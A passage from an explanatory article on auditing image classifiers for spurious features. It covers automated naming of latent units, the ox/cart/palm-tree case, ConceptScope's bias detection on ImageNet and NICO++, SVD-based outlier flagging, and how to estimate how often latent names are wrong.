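GPT-4.1's tissue names were worse when it saw only the most strongly activating images (F1 of 64%) than when it saw a broader selection (70%). Meissen and colleagues suggest, as an example, that a unit for unusually pale staining may be most active on empty slides, which are pale but contain no tissue to be stained. A name based on those images would miss the staining. Generated pairs of pictures, which had slightly improved the names for faces, also made the tissue names worse. It is much less clear how a slide of densely packed cells should look without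 that property than how a face should look without glasses.

### Oxen, carts and palm trees

The same kinds of fault occur in classifiers of everyday photographs. Dreyer and colleagues audited the class "ox" in a network trained on ImageNet, using lists of phrases for valid features, such as "curved horns", and for things likely to appear alongside oxen, such as "cart". Several neurons that mattered for "ox" matched carts, palm trees or Indian people. Some of these associations were missing from an earlier list, and the researchers found them by examining neurons that matched no phrase.

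To test whether this affected the answers, they had an image generator draw the companions without an ox and compared the network's "ox" scores for these pictures with those for real photographs of oxen. When the pictures showed one companion at a time, the AUC was above 0.98, so real oxen nearly always scored higher. When they showed an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five answers for more than half of the pictures. The test depends on the pictures containing no oxen, and a generator asked for such a scene might well add one.

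A comparison with a second network supports the name "palm tree". The audit had found palm-tree neurons in the first network but not in the second, and replacing savanna with palm trees in the generated scenes affected the first network much more. The generator also added an ox by mistake, but the ox should have raised both networks' scores, so it probably does not explain the difference.

### Finding what accompanies each class

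An auditor can also examine an image collection before anyone trains a classifier on it. In *ConceptScope*, Choi and Lim (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on CLIP's activations for ImageNet and kept 3,103 of its 32,768 units, discarding those that never responded strongly or that responded to too many images. GPT-4o named each unit from its top five images, for about $7 in total.

As a check on the names, another model named the same images. The two sets of names had an average similarity of 0.75 according to one text model and 0.86 according to another. The paper describes this as strong agreement. But the text model with the higher average also gave 0.81 to the pair "textured" and "knitted fringe", and these names lead to very different predictions about new images. Comparing randomly paired names would show how much similarity to expect by chance.

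The names play no part in the rest of the method, which sorts the units for each class by whether they belong to the object or merely accompany it. It covers the region where a unit is active and measures how much less the picture resembles the class name according to CLIP. It then keeps only that region and measures again. In one photograph from the class "freight car", the similarity was 0.25 for the whole picture, 0.20 with the train covered, and 0.27 with only the train visible. The alignment score averages two ratios:

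(0.25/0.20 + 0.27/0.25) / 2 ≈ 1.17

The method treats a unit as part of the class if its average over many photographs is high. Units for railway tracks and graffiti scored lower, so they count as context. The method flags a context unit as a bias if it is unusually active for a class.

CLIP might itself associate a class with its usual background, so Choi and Lim pasted albatrosses onto pictures of ocean and forest. CLIP gave the ocean versions a higher similarity to "albatross" than the forest versions (0.281 against 0.252). However, the "ocean" unit had an alignment score of at most 0.88 on either background, while the "seabird" unit scored at least 1.05. The method therefore sorted the two units correctly in this small test, which used only one kind of bird.

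They also tested the method on image collections with known biases. In the NICO++ training photographs, for example, each of six classes mostly appears with its own kind of background, such as mammals with rocks. For each bias, they took the ten test images that most strongly activated the corresponding unit and counted how many showed the expected background or attribute. The table compares the results with those of three earlier methods, which look for biases in a trained classifier's mistakes. The percentages after NICO++ give the share of training images with the usual background.

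| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | NICO++ (75%) | NICO++ (90%) | NICO++ (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOMINO | 90% | 87% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| FACTS | 100% | 100% | 55% | 61% | 61% |
| ViG-Bias | 100% | 100% | 60% | 67% | 65% |
| ConceptScope | 100% | 100% | 73% | 73% | 74% |

Picking images at random would score about 17% on NICO++ and 50% on *Waterbirds*, so the NICO++ results are more impressive. But these scores use only the ten top images per bias, which are weak evidence of how a unit responds to the rest. A separate test used all the test images from six labelled collections, and the best unit for each property had an average F1 of 0.72, ranging from 0.55 for emotions to 0.83 for objects.

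For ordinary collections, Choi and Lim had no list of biases to check their findings against, so they give examples. They report that about 75% of ImageNet's leatherback sea turtles are on beaches and 15% are underwater, that necklaces often appear on mannequins, and that bridegrooms often appear in East Asian settings. People could check such claims by, for example, counting how many of a hundred random turtle photographs show a beach.

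Classifiers also seem to rely on these companions. The researchers split ImageNet's validation photographs by whether the object and its usual companion were each stronger than average for the class. Across 34 classifiers, accuracy was highest when both were strong, and lower when only the object was strong. The lower accuracy may reflect this reliance, but photographs without the usual companion may also be harder for other reasons.

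### Flagging unusual photographs

Concept directions can also help people find individual images to inspect. In *Concept Discovery and Dataset Exploration with Singular Value Decomposition*, Graziani, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) used a method closely related to principal component analysis to find directions in a classifier's latent space, and kept those that mattered for its predictions. They flagged images whose positions along these directions were unusual, including a drawing among photographs, a picture showing both a shovel and a lawn mower, and a close-up of two ants on wood that looked like a cliff.

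The method flagged 23% of a sample of ImageNet's training photographs. The classifier correctly classified 90% of the flagged images, 93% of the others, and 92% of images flagged using a random direction. On 1,000 new photographs, accuracy was 73% for flagged images and 78% for the rest. Only about 220 of these photographs were flagged, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The examples show that the method can find faulty photographs, but Graziani and colleagues don't report how many flagged images had a wrong or ambiguous label. Inspecting equal numbers of flagged and unflagged images would show how much work the method saves.

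Looking for unusual images is also a poor way to find a confound that affects most of a class. If nearly all the horses in a collection stand on pasture, the method will tend to flag the horse on the beach, which is the photograph an analyst most needs to keep.

### How often names are wrong

These audits show that unwanted visual properties that occur alongside the intended ones influence real classifiers, and that experts can catch some of them. The audits can't establish how common the problem is, because researchers tend to publish striking failures and successful repairs, and can only audit systems they can access. DeGrave and colleagues wanted to include other well-known skin classifiers, but the developers declined to share the full models.

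Dreyer and colleagues checked 26 more ImageNet classes and found that spurious or background features mattered in every one, such as snow for "shovel" and a child for "screwdriver". This result isn't really an estimate of how common the problem is, because they counted a neuron as valid if it fitted a list of about 15 phrases, and the result depends on how complete each list was. They also treated backgrounds inconsistently, accepting "running through snow" as a valid feature of a red fox and "open water view" as a valid feature of a pier.

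Choi and Lim found an average of 2.45 biases per class. They counted a context unit as a bias if its average activation was at least one standard deviation above the mean for that class's context units. Because this threshold is relative, even a carefully balanced collection would probably have some units above it.

A reliable estimate of how many latents are misnamed would start with a random sample from a system not chosen for its faults. The auditors would record each latent's name, then test it on images where the named property and the features that usually accompany it appear separately, and publish every result. Even a sample of 50 latents would be informative. If 10 had the wrong name, the share of misnamed latents in the whole system would probably be between 11% and 33%.
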